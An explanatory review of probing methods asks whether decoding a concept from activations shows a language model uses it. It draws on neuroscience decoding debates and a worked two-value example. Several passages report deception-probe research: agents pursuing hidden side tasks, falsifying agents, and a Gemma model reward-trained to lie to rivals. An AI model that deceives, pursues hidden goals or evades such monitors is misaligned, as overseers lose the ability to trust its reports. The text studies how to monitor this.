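# Decoding Versus Use: What Probes Show About Safety Concepts Inside Language Models

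## What a probe measures and what it means for a model to use a concept

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the numbers a language model computes internally. The property can be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or relevant to safety, such as whether an answer is deceptive. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the method first flourished in 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued the linguistic information that models carry. Safety researchers now train probes to catch misbehaving AI agents. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for this purpose, each labeled for whether it contains a lie.

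A high score from a deception probe for an answer shows that the model's internal state carries information associated with deception. It leaves open whether the model's later computation uses that information, and whether the answer would have been different without it. Brain researchers face the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that visual category can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

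### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a large model it is thousands of numbers long.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the information at a single token. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic is:

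stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running list the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original list plus everything that earlier components have added.

A transformer does not automatically clear information from its residual stream. One component can write information that another reads a few layers later, and that information may remain in the stream even if nothing reads it again. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. A probe at a late layer can still decode it, so a transformer can easily contain decodable information that is no longer used to produce the output.

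### How researchers train and score a linear probe

The most common probes are linear. Researchers run the model on labelled examples and save the activation at one layer and one token of each example. The probe computes a score by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. Logistic regression, the usual method, converts this score into a probability, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. Together, the weights define the probe direction, a direction in the space of all possible activations.

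Another method takes less compute because it requires no fitting. Researchers use the difference between the average activations of the deceptive and honest examples as the direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes both methods among its lie detectors. If either kind of probe predicts the labels of examples outside its training data, the concept is decodable at that layer.

Researchers choose the name for a probe's concept, and the training labels often cover less than the name suggests. Hollinsworth and colleagues target "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, rather than deception, because that word usually implies intent. Belief is also hard to establish, so their training examples are statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Their probes were not trained to detect answers that are true but misleading.

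The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The strongest probes in *Telling FIBS*, which are larger than linear ones, reach 0.987 at picking out an agent's steps towards a hidden side task. But AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, and acting on the scores requires choosing one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a linear probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold is set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it is set for 1%.

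### Changing an activation to see what happens

To find out what a model does with an activation, researchers alter it in the middle of a run and compare the outputs.

Ablation removes something from a model's activations, most crudely by setting a value to zero. A more targeted form projects out a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. For an activation h and a probe direction w, the result is h − (h·w / w·w)w, where h·w is the probe's weighted sum. Afterwards, the probe gives every input the same score.

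Even after one direction is removed, a newly trained probe may still find the concept along another. Erasure is stricter and aims to leave nothing that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this succeeds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, and derives the smallest edit that meets this condition. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept after such an edit. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover it too.

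In steering, researchers add a direction to the activation and check whether the model's behaviour shifts towards the concept. In patching, they run the model on an input that has the concept, save part of the activation, and use it to replace the corresponding part during a run on an input that lacks the concept.

Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, which should weaken without it. Steering and patching insert the direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution against reading too much into either result. If the behaviour doesn't change after a removal, the model may still have used the information, because a redundant copy or another pathway could have preserved the output. Steering can succeed by disturbing features other than the intended one.

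### Four claims that a successful probe can seem to support

Someone who says that a probe "found deception in the model" could mean any of these:

- The information is decodable. A classifier can predict the label from activations it has not seen.
- The probe reads the named concept, and not a confound, meaning something else that varied with the concept in the data.
- The model uses the information. Later computation reads it, and the output depends on it.
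- The model uses the direction the probe found, and not some other trace of the same concept.

High accuracy on held-out examples establishes decodability and nothing further on the list.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that an accurate probe can be mislabeled. In a simple game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a "truth" probe trained only on those trials could equally be a "required answer" probe. On rival trials the two are always opposite. Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that reward training had taught to lie to rivals every time. On rival trials with this model, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of cases backwards.

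Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the bit was still decodable. An observer who saw only the earlier probe's results might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth from its own activations. The probes trained on both kinds also had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu does not credit the whole gain to untangling the labels. Because the prompt states the bit, these probes may be reading a retained copy of it. Control tasks with random labels guard against probes that merely memorise, but they would not have exposed the tangled labels, because the earlier probe had learned a real regularity.

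This kind of mix-up is easy to make with deception. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask separately how a model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine its output. A classifier trained to distinguish lies from honest answers could detect either representation, their combination, or an instruction to lie.

Use is harder to define. *LEACE* calls the notion "vague and application-specific" and gives only a necessary condition, that the output must carry information about the concept. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a fuller, counterfactual definition. A model uses the information that an activation carries about a property if reducing that information, as the later layers decode it, makes the model do worse at its task. The intervention must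 leave the activation otherwise unchanged.

The *AgentDecept* result illustrates that a probe can decode a behavior from activations that were not used to produce it. The probe was applied to activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Google's Gemini. It separated falsifying runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.979, but those activations could not have caused the falsifications, because Gemini produced them.

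Harding's definition includes the phrase "as the later layers decode it", which is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how those layers decode a property. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might decode it, and sees no reason to expect any single probe to match the way they actually do. Properly removing a property should therefore lower the information about it available to every plausible probe, not only the one a researcher trained.

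Whether a model uses the information and whether it uses the probe's direction need separate tests. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe works on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers alter the inputs that determine the property being probed. It is steerable if changing the activations shows that the model uses the signal to choose actions. But a failed steering test is ambiguous, because the model may ignore the property or read it along a different direction.

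*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's parent category could be linearly decoded in all four models studied. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoded directions often gave reasonable accuracy but only weakly controlled which word the model predicted. This is evidence that the model does not use those directions, but much weaker evidence that it does not use the categories at all.

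### A model with two activation values

A model small enough to work out by hand can use a concept while largely ignoring the direction that a probe finds. Let the concept c be +1 or −1, equally often. The activation has two values:

a = c + noise with standard deviation 1

b = 2c + noise with standard deviation 0.5

The two noises are independent and normally distributed. The model outputs "yes" when a is above 0 and "no" otherwise, so b does not affect the output. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the output matches c 84% of the time, because a has the wrong sign only when its noise outweighs the concept.

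A probe can read c much more reliably from b than from a. The averages of b for the two values of c are eight standard deviations apart, while those of a are two apart. The best linear probe weights each value by its dependence on c divided by the variance of its noise, which is 1/1 = 1 for a and 2/0.25 = 8 for b, so the score is a + 8b. The score averages +17 or −17, depending on c, with a standard deviation of about 4.1, and its sign is right over 99.99% of the time. The b term supplies 16 of the average score of 17.

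The probe recovers c almost without error, even though the model gets c wrong about one time in six. Three removal experiments each lead to a different conclusion about whether the model uses c.

| Change to the activation | What the model then reads in place of a | Output matches c |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | 84% |
| Set b to zero | a | 84% |
| Project out the probe direction | (64a − 8b)/65 | 77% |
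| Erase all linear information about c | (16a − 8b)/17 | 50% |

Setting b to zero has no effect, although b supplies nearly all of the probe's score. A researcher who located the concept in b and looked no further would wrongly conclude that the model ignores c.

Projecting out the probe direction lowers the model's accuracy by only seven points. The model now outputs "yes" when 8a − b is above zero. That quantity averages +6 or −6, with a standard deviation of about 8, so it has the right sign 77% of the time. A new probe trained on what remains would also be right 77% of the time, so the projection left much of the information in place. Even the seven-point drop is misleading, because it comes entirely from the b term, which the projection added to the value that determines the model's output. The projection also multiplies a by 64/65, but that cannot change its sign.

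Erasure has to equalize the averages of (a, b) for the two values of c, which start at (1, 2) when c is +1 and (−1, −2) when c is −1. The LEACE edit measures the concept with the probe's weights but subtracts along the line that joins the two averages. The model then reads a value proportional to 2a − b, in which the concept cancels (2c − 2c = 0). Only noise remains, so the output's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. In this example, a nonlinear reader can't recover the concept either, because the noise has the same distribution for both values of c.

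The model therefore uses c through a, while the probe reads mostly b. If we set a to zero and leave b alone, the model no longer uses c. It outputs "no" every time and is right half the time, but a probe on b would still be right over 99.99% of the time.

### Steering the same model

To make the model treat an average c = −1 input like an average c = +1 input, steering has to raise a by 2. The probe direction (1, 8) points mostly along b, so a push of one unit along it raises a by only 0.12, and raising a by 2 takes a push of about 16 units. That is more than six times the typical length of an activation in this model, which is 2.5. The push also moves b by 16, when b is normally near +2 or −2. This does no harm here because nothing uses b, but in a real model other components might use it, and they would receive values far outside their normal range.

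A more ordinary-sized push changes the probe's score much more than the model's behaviour. On inputs where c is −1, a push of 2.5 units raises the average probe score from −17 to about +3, so the probe classifies most of these inputs as +1. The model answers "yes" 25% of the time, up from 16%.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding probe weights to an activation a "type mismatch". The weights are a rule for reading activations, but steering treats them as an activation. When Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verb forms this way, the model also became more likely to produce unrelated words such as "to". For activations that feed directly into the model's output probabilities, they derive an alternative that minimizes these side effects.

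A probe can even give weight to a value that carries no information about the concept. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a case with two values, one equal to a signal plus a disturbance and the other equal to the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best readout gives both values weights of equal size. The standard correction in neuroscience is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the recordings, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does for magnetic recordings of brain activity. In the two-value model with a and b, this correction turns (1, 8) into a multiple of (1, 2), the difference between the class averages. Steering along (1, 2) raises a by 2 with a push of about 4.5 units, compared with 16 along (1, 8). The corrected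 direction shows where the concept appears in the activation, but it still gives b twice the weight of a, even though the model uses only a.

In real models the two kinds of direction often look close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion, the average is 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it is 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.94 can still differ considerably in how strongly they affect the output. For example, (1, 8) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but a push along one must be more than three times as long as a push along the other to have the same effect.

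## The view that what can be decoded is represented, and neuroscience's objection

Neuroscientists have trained classifiers on brain scans since 2001, and many have concluded from a classifier's success that the brain represents whatever the classifier decoded. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this inference the decoder's dictum, which holds that successfully decoding information from patterns of neural activity gives "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent".

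Ritchie and colleagues use an undemanding definition of "represent", by which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) uses the word in much the same way, for activity whose function is to convey information to later brain regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. The dictum that what can be decoded is represented therefore implies something very close to the claim that what can be decoded is used. Ritchie and colleagues think the dictum is false, but the reasoning behind it is respectable, and parts of that reasoning are stronger for language models than for brains.

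### Why decoding looks like evidence of representation

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, usually 2 to 3 mm on a side, and records one number per voxel at each moment. Researchers used to average the voxels in a region and check whether the average rose more for one kind of picture than for another. Pattern analysis instead trains a classifier on the individual voxel values. The classifier is usually linear, so the procedure is the same as training a linear probe.

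Averaging activity across voxels can hide differences between the responses to two kinds of image. Suppose that faces produce responses of 3 and 1 in two voxels and houses produce 1 and 3. The average is 2 for both, but subtracting the second voxel's response from the first gives 2 for faces and −2 for houses. James Haxby and colleagues found something similar in 2001. Earlier work with averages had picked out one patch of the temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, as a specialised module for faces. Haxby's group left that patch out of the analysis and could still tell from the surrounding activity when people were looking at faces.

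Patterns across voxels matter because many neuroscientists think that the brain encodes information in populations of neurons. A single neuron responds to a range of inputs, and the joint response of many neurons identifies the input. If so, a pattern across voxels is closer than the voxels' average to what the brain uses. And if a population represents something, it must be possible to decode it, since otherwise the population's response would not be a code.

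The case for thinking that the brain uses the information a classifier finds depends on the format of that information. The cells that carry signals out of the retina already contain all the information the visual system will get about a scene, including whether it shows a cat. But cats and dogs are tangled together in those signals, and much of vision consists of rearranging the information until later cells can act on it. A linear classifier detects only information that a weighted sum can extract, and one neuron computes roughly such a sum from its inputs. So linear decodability indicates, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas put it, that a downstream neuron that receives enough of the pattern could read the information out. Researchers often call such information "explicit".

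Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the inference much stronger by requiring that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs also work on cats and dogs it was not trained on. Distinguishing one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog shows almost nothing, because any two images produce different responses even in the retina. If the classifier works on new animals using responses from a late visual area, but fails using responses from the retina, then the brain has done some processing that makes the category readable, and it is natural to suppose that something in the brain reads it.

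### The parallel argument for language models

The resemblance between a linear classifier and a neuron is an idealisation for brains but nearly exact for transformers. A unit in an MLP computes the same kind of weighted sum of the (rescaled) residual stream as a linear probe, then passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Attention modules also begin with weighted sums of the stream, and the score of each possible next token at the end of the network is another weighted sum. A later component could therefore have had any direction that a linear probe finds as its weights.

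There is also evidence that models arrange concepts in this way. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions in their activations. This fits well with the finding that a word's parent category is linearly decodable in four different models. Training rewards a model only for better outputs, and the residual stream has limited room, so a defender of the dictum can ask why a model would compute a concept and put it in a readable format without using it.

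The argument is strongest for concepts the model has to work out. It is weaker for anything the prompt states outright, such as the secret bit in Jayabahu's game, because the model may simply have retained it.

### Information needs a receiver

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the trouble with the dictum to a missing part of Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's scheme has a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. Neuroscientists took over the first two and, de-Wit and colleagues argue, mostly forgot the third.

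Their example is a thermostat, in which a temperature gauge is the transmitter, a wire is the channel and a heater is the receiver. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each burst of current turns the heater on if it is off and off if it is on. In a third, only the timing of the pulses matters, and a steady current does nothing. An engineer who measured only the current could not tell which design was in use. We can extend the example by disconnecting the wire at the heater's end. The current in the wire still varies with the temperature, so the engineer can still decode the temperature from it, but the heater no longer receives anything.

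Conversely, a signal that looks like noise to one receiver can carry a message to another, as in encryption. For example, flipping each bit of the message 1011 where the random key 0110 has a 1 gives the encrypted message 1101. If every key is equally likely, the encrypted bits alone reveal nothing about the original message, but a receiver with the key can recover all of it. Neither a decoder's success nor its failure therefore shows whether the system uses the information.

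In brain decoding, experimenters usually ask what they can learn from the recorded activity, a stance De-Wit and colleagues call "experimenter-as-receiver". Under "cortex-as-receiver", they ask what the rest of the brain can learn from that activity. The first stance is legitimate for lie detection and for testing coma patients for consciousness, because the experimenter is the intended receiver in those cases. Claims about how the brain works need the second stance.

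Because of how brain areas are connected, a classifier can decode information from one area that the next area cannot use. The primary visual cortex, V1, sends much of its output to a neighbouring area called V2, and each part of V2 takes input from only a small region of V1. A classifier trained on fMRI data often combines voxels from the whole of V1, so it may depend on a combination that no cell in V2 could form. Cells further on, which take input from a wider region, perhaps could.

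Maps in the visual cortex are a more striking case. Neurons that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field lie next to each other in V1, so a researcher can tell where an object was from where the cortex is active. But a distant neuron receives no information about whether two of its inputs come from neighbouring cells. De-Wit and colleagues describe a patient, known as AG, whose maps look qualitatively normal despite massive loss of vision in behavioural tests. A map that an experimenter can read is therefore not enough for sight. The fault in AG could lie in whatever should read the maps, though, so the case doesn't show that healthy brains ignore the activity in them.

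### What the classifiers were reading in V1

V1 should be the easiest case for the view that what can be decoded is represented. Its neurons respond to lines of particular orientations, and nobody disputes that the brain uses this information. In 2005, two research groups showed that a classifier could tell from fMRI scans of V1 which way a pattern of stripes was tilted. De Lange and Ekman (*Framing orientation selectivity*, 2018) recall that the result met with both excitement and scepticism, because the decoding should not have worked. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide, whereas a 3 mm voxel in V1 contains about 40,000 neurons and should include every orientation in roughly equal measure.

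The first explanation was that voxels sample orientation columns unevenly. By chance, one voxel might contain slightly more columns for horizontal lines and another slightly more for vertical ones, and a classifier could combine hundreds of these small biases. On this account, the classifier detects a blurred version of the brain's own code.

A rival explanation is that the classifier reads a much coarser pattern, because parts of V1 may respond a little more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. As *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* explains, stripes that tilt to the left point roughly at the centre from the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so they would activate the corresponding quarters of V1 more strongly. A classifier could then identify the tilt by comparing activity across the quarters, without any signal from the columns.

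Vignetting is the explanation that most weakened the dictum. Experimenters show the stripes inside a frame, often a disc with a hole in the middle. Where the frame cuts off the stripes, the image gains extra patterns of contrast that depend on the angle between the stripes and the edge. Neurons that prefer no orientation can respond to these patterns. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* tested this explanation by changing the frame while keeping the stripes the same. A computational model without orientation preferences correctly predicted that the pattern of activity would reverse, with vertical stripes in one frame producing the same bias as horizontal stripes in the other.

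The same study compared voxel sizes. Smaller voxels mix fewer columns, so a signal from columns should grow as voxels shrink, while a signal from the frame should not change. Shrinking the voxels from 2 mm to 0.9 mm made no difference, and the study concludes that vignetting is the main source of orientation information in fMRI with voxels of 1 mm or larger.

The dispute continued. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* defends the claim in its title, and *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* argues for sensitivity to fine-grained patterns. One tool in this debate is a pair of spirals that cross the radial direction at 45 degrees on opposite sides. A preference for radial lines favours neither spiral, so it should help little in telling them apart. De Lange and Ekman also thought that the vignetting model's predictions matched the measured activity only modestly,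 leaving room for other sources.

Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, fitted two models to every voxel in scans of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One model could respond to contrast and fine detail but treated all orientations alike, so any orientation preference it seemed to show had to come from vignetting. The other could weight orientations separately. The two predicted new responses about equally well, each explaining around 3% of the variance. In the voxels with the cleanest signals, however, the model with orientation did better, and it revealed a smooth map with a preference for roughly radial lines. The map was almost unchanged after Roth and colleagues removed everything the simpler model could explain.

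fMRI can detect real orientation preferences in V1, but the classifiers of the previous decade had probably succeeded mainly for another reason. Anyone who used them to infer that V1 codes orientation reached a true conclusion from evidence that hardly supported it. In a less familiar brain area, the same kind of inference could have led to a false conclusion, with nothing to correct it.

### Why motion decodes better from the wrong area

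Applied to visual motion, the dictum implies that V1 represents motion better than area MT does, which neuroscientists know to be false. MT is specialised for motion. In monkeys, about 85% of MT neurons prefer a particular direction, and they are arranged in columns. Only 20–30% of V1 neurons prefer a direction, and they have no such columns. Yet in one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, classification accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in the human counterpart of MT.

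Wang, Merriam and colleagues (2014) worked out why in *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex*. They showed people dots drifting in one of eight directions inside a ring. As in earlier studies, direction was easier to decode from V1 and its neighbours than from MT, even when the classifier had the same number of voxels from each area. The reason was a bias in the early areas, where responses were strongest near the edge of the ring the dots were coming from and faded with distance from it. If the dots drift rightwards, the left edge produces the strongest response. Because V1 contains a map of the visual field, a classifier can infer the direction of motion from where activity peaks.

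When Wang and colleagues changed the shape of the window the dots were seen through, the bias changed with it. They found no such bias in MT, and concluded that fMRI motion decoding has "little or no dependence" on how the brain organises its motion-selective neurons.

A second factor may lower the score for MT. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* cites proposals that MT columns for opposite directions lie side by side. A voxel that straddles two of them would average their responses and lose the direction. If that is right, V1's score was too high because of the window and MT's was too low because of the scanner's resolution, so comparing them gives very little evidence about which area processes motion.

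Ritchie and colleagues draw their main argument from cases like these. Neuroscientists already distrusted nonlinear classifiers because a flexible enough one can extract nearly anything from a brain area, including information that no neuron could use. Linear classifiers seemed safe because neurons could also compute weighted sums. But a linear classifier is also "greedy". It will use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, and nothing in its training favours the one that the brain computes. Its success is therefore not evidence that any neuron reads the pattern this way, even if a neuron could.

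### Decoding binary numbers from decimal digits

Even if the experimenter avoids all these artefacts and the decoder works on items it was not trained on, the features it relies on may not be part of the code. A simple simulation with numbers shows how this can happen.

In one simulation, each whole number from 0 to 99,999 is written as five decimal digits and as seventeen binary digits, which stand in for voxels. A researcher who suspects that this "brain area" codes numbers in decimal fits a linear regression on 90% of the numbers to predict each binary digit from the five decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the researcher predicts a binary pattern and ranks all 10,000 real patterns by how close they are to the prediction. Guessing would put the correct pattern at the 50th percentile on average. The regression puts it at about the 70th, a highly significant improvement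 on chance.

The method needs only a systematic relation between the two notations, so it succeeds even though the binary code contains no decimal digits. The leading binary digit stands for 65,536, so it is 0 whenever the first decimal digit is 5 or less and 1 whenever that digit is 7 or more. Even the last binary digit, which marks odd numbers, is slightly correlated with the size of the last decimal digit, because odd decimal digits average 5 and even ones average 4.

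The result does rule out a random assignment of binary patterns to numbers, because the method would then have failed on new numbers. But it can't single out the decimal features among the many others that are systematically related to the code. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a related mistake, the "feature fallacy". Weighted sums of one set of features can produce another set, so a linear model that succeeds with one might have done equally well with the other.

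Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A neuroscientist trains a classifier on brain scans to tell whether people were looking at pictures of living or non-living things. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. The neuroscientist dies before publishing, and a colleague finds the pictures and scans without the labels. The colleague notices the difference in size and trains an equally good classifier for it. The scans give no reason to prefer one label to the other.

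Researchers could separate size from being alive by collecting scans for large living things and small non-living ones. Gessell and colleagues accept that this is the best response in practice, but say that another overlapping category could always remain. This is too demanding as an objection to decoding in particular, since any experiment might have an unnoticed confound, but it is a sound warning that a decoder may detect something other than the category it is labelled with. Jayabahu's rival trials separated the truth from the required answer in a language model, much as these scans would separate size from being alive.

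### Three replies on behalf of the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues list six publications, some by the people who developed the methods, that infer representation from decoding or come close to it. They are responding to a defence scientists sometimes give, that no competent researcher makes this mistake. Gessell and colleagues add more examples, including one whose stated aim is to "directly probe how information is represented" in visual areas. The habit persists in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, a 2026 study of two macaques that decoded the orientation of stripes along most of the visual pathway. In one animal, accuracy was 66.1% in V1 and 59.9% in a late area called TE, compared with 50% by chance. The title describes this result as "coding", although the heading above the results uses the more cautious phrase "presence of orientation information".

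Still, the reply is partly right. Some researchers use decoding only to show that attention or expectation changes the processing in an area, and make no claim about what the area represents. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte's earlier work as an example of the dictum, but in 2019 he and Douglas wrote that decoded information *might* serve as a representation. The field may have no settled view. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery describe their finding that neuroscientists and psychologists seem unsure what kind of brain activity amounts to representation.

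A different defence restricts the dictum to the areas where decoding works best. The motion results count against this, because decoding worked best in the wrong area. Low decoding accuracy can also mislead. Ritchie and colleagues cite a macaque study in which fMRI could not decode a face's identity from an area whose individual neurons carry strong information about it. According to de-Wit and colleagues, the neurons tuned to different faces are probably spread so evenly that every voxel contains the same mixture.

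The remaining defence, that decoded information must be in use if it predicts what a person does, is stronger but inconclusive. Some decodable patterns do track people's mistakes while others don't, but a brain area can carry information that correlates with what drives behaviour even if that information is never read in that form. Ritchie and colleagues give V1 as an example. Its activity can predict whether someone perceives a visual illusion, but V1 codes simple features such as brightness and orientation, and it may only influence the later processing that determines what the person perceives. De-Wit and colleagues would add that the motor areas that control the button press receive no direct input from V1, so linking V1 to the press leaves out every receiver in between.

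Ritchie and colleagues propose to repair the inference with a tighter link to behaviour. The geometry of the activity, meaning which patterns lie close together and how far each lies from a category boundary, should predict people's judgements and reaction times through an established psychological model. They argue that information which does this can hardly be in the wrong format. That seems too quick, because a clear, typical picture of an animal might both produce a more distinctive pattern in some unused area and speed up the response. Distance from the boundary would then predict reaction time even if the brain never used that pattern. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that such results are not sufficient.

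Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, allows researchers to say that a brain state represents something only if later brain areas can decode it. The main example is a study of face-selective cells in macaques by Chang and Tsao, who could reconstruct any human face from the activity of about 200 cells. Each cell computes a weighted sum of the face's measurements, some for its shape and some for features such as skin texture. Chang and Tsao suggest that the brain decodes these cells linearly, as they did. Heemskerk grants that this hypothesis still needs its own test, so the dictum that what can be decoded is represented serves only to generate hypotheses about what the brain uses.

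Information that a system uses must be decodable by something, so successful decoding should raise our confidence that the system uses the information at least a little. How much depends on how often unused information can also be decoded. Suppose, for illustration, that a linear classifier succeeds on 95% of the properties a system uses, and that before seeing the result we think use is as likely as not. If the classifier succeeds on only 10% of unused properties, a success raises the probability of use from 50% to 90%. If it succeeds on 80% of them, the probability rises to only 54%. Defenders of the dictum have in effect assumed something like the 10% figure. The work on V1 and MT suggests that, at least for fMRI, the true figure is much closer to 80%.

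### How far the comparison with language models holds

Much of the difficulty in neuroscience comes from the instruments. An fMRI voxel averages tens of thousands of neurons and measures them through their blood supply. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a brain decoder's errors may therefore come from noisy or incomplete measurement as well as from the neural code. Better scanners help, and *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI* (2026) works at the scale of individual columns. Language models don't have this problem, because researchers can record every activation value exactly and repeat the run with identical results. A probe can't depend on unevenly sampled columns or miss a concept because the recording averaged it away, though it can still make errors because of poor training or a nonlinear format.

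The anatomical objection also loses much of its force. A cell in V2 receives input from a small part of V1, while every later layer of a transformer reads from the entire residual stream at each token. A linear probe on the stream at one token uses nothing that the next layer lacks. (A probe that combines several layers, or averages over a whole answer, does go beyond what a single MLP unit receives.)

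Vignetting, however, does carry over to language models. It comes from the stimulus rather than the scanner, so perfect recordings would not remove it. De Lange and Ekman warn that it can also affect direct electrical recordings from neurons, and *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* finds the same dependence on the stimulus in another brain region and species. In a language-model experiment, the counterpart of the frame is anything in the prompts that varies with the label, such as an instruction to lie that appears only in the deceptive examples.

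The receiver problem applies fully to language models. The two-value model in the previous section had no measurement error, yet its probe relied mostly on a value that the model never read. Exact recording also doesn't solve the problem for leftover information in a residual stream, or for cases like the GLM-4.7-Flash probe that detected Gemini's falsifications.

Unlike brain researchers, model researchers know the receivers' weights, so in principle they can check whether any later component responds to a probe's direction. In practice, almost all of the thousands of later units respond slightly to any direction, because two random directions in a stream of 4,000 values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. It is hard to tell from the weights whether these small responses add up to an effect on the output. Researchers can measure that effect by changing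 the activation, with far more control than neuroscientists have when they stimulate or silence a brain area.

Exact recording also makes concepts easier to decode. Suppose a concept shifts each of 4,000 activation values by a tenth of that value's standard deviation, and the values otherwise vary independently. Any single value would reveal the concept with 52% accuracy, barely above chance. The best weighted sum of all 4,000 separates the two cases by 0.1 × √4,000, or about 6.3 standard deviations, and is right 99.9% of the time. Measurement noise in a brain scan would hide many signals this faint. In a language model, a probe with enough training examples can combine them all, whether or not any later component does. Classifiers may therefore be able to decode a larger share of unused properties in language models than in brains, and the strength of the dictum depends on that share.

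## The view that only an intervention shows use

Classifiers can decode information that a model doesn't use. Many neuroscientists and interpretability researchers think that the only way to show use is to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Some of their best evidence comes from experiments on monkeys, in which interfering with the brain area that best predicted a decision had less effect than interfering with another area.

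### Stimulating the neurons that respond to motion

The classic positive case comes from area MT, a brain region specialised for motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which rhesus monkeys watched a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest moved at random, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together. A monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots moving together at which it chose correctly on 82% of trials.

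The experimenters first destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT with a toxin. Thresholds rose to three to eight times their old level on the side of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. They stayed the same on the other side, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes, so the damage had not just made it inattentive. But this shows only that the monkey needs MT for the task. As Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might supply a general drive to some other area that holds the signals about direction.

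Next, they checked whether MT carries a good enough signal for the task. For one neuron, they calculated how well an observer could do the task by counting its spikes and comparing the count with that of a hypothetical neuron that was identical but preferred the opposite direction. The observer's threshold was 4.4%, lower than the monkey's 6.1% on the same trials. A decoder reading this neuron could therefore have outperformed the monkey, but that doesn't show that the monkey used the neuron's signal.

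The last experiment tested whether MT supplied only a general drive. MT's cells are grouped in columns by the direction they prefer, so a weak current through an electrode excites mainly cells with the same preference. On half the trials, the experimenters applied 10-microamp pulses, 200 a second, for as long as the dots were on the screen. The current shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, whereas a general drive should have favoured neither answer. In language-model terms, this is steering, and it worked in the direction predicted from recordings of the same neurons.

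### Silencing the area that best predicts the choice

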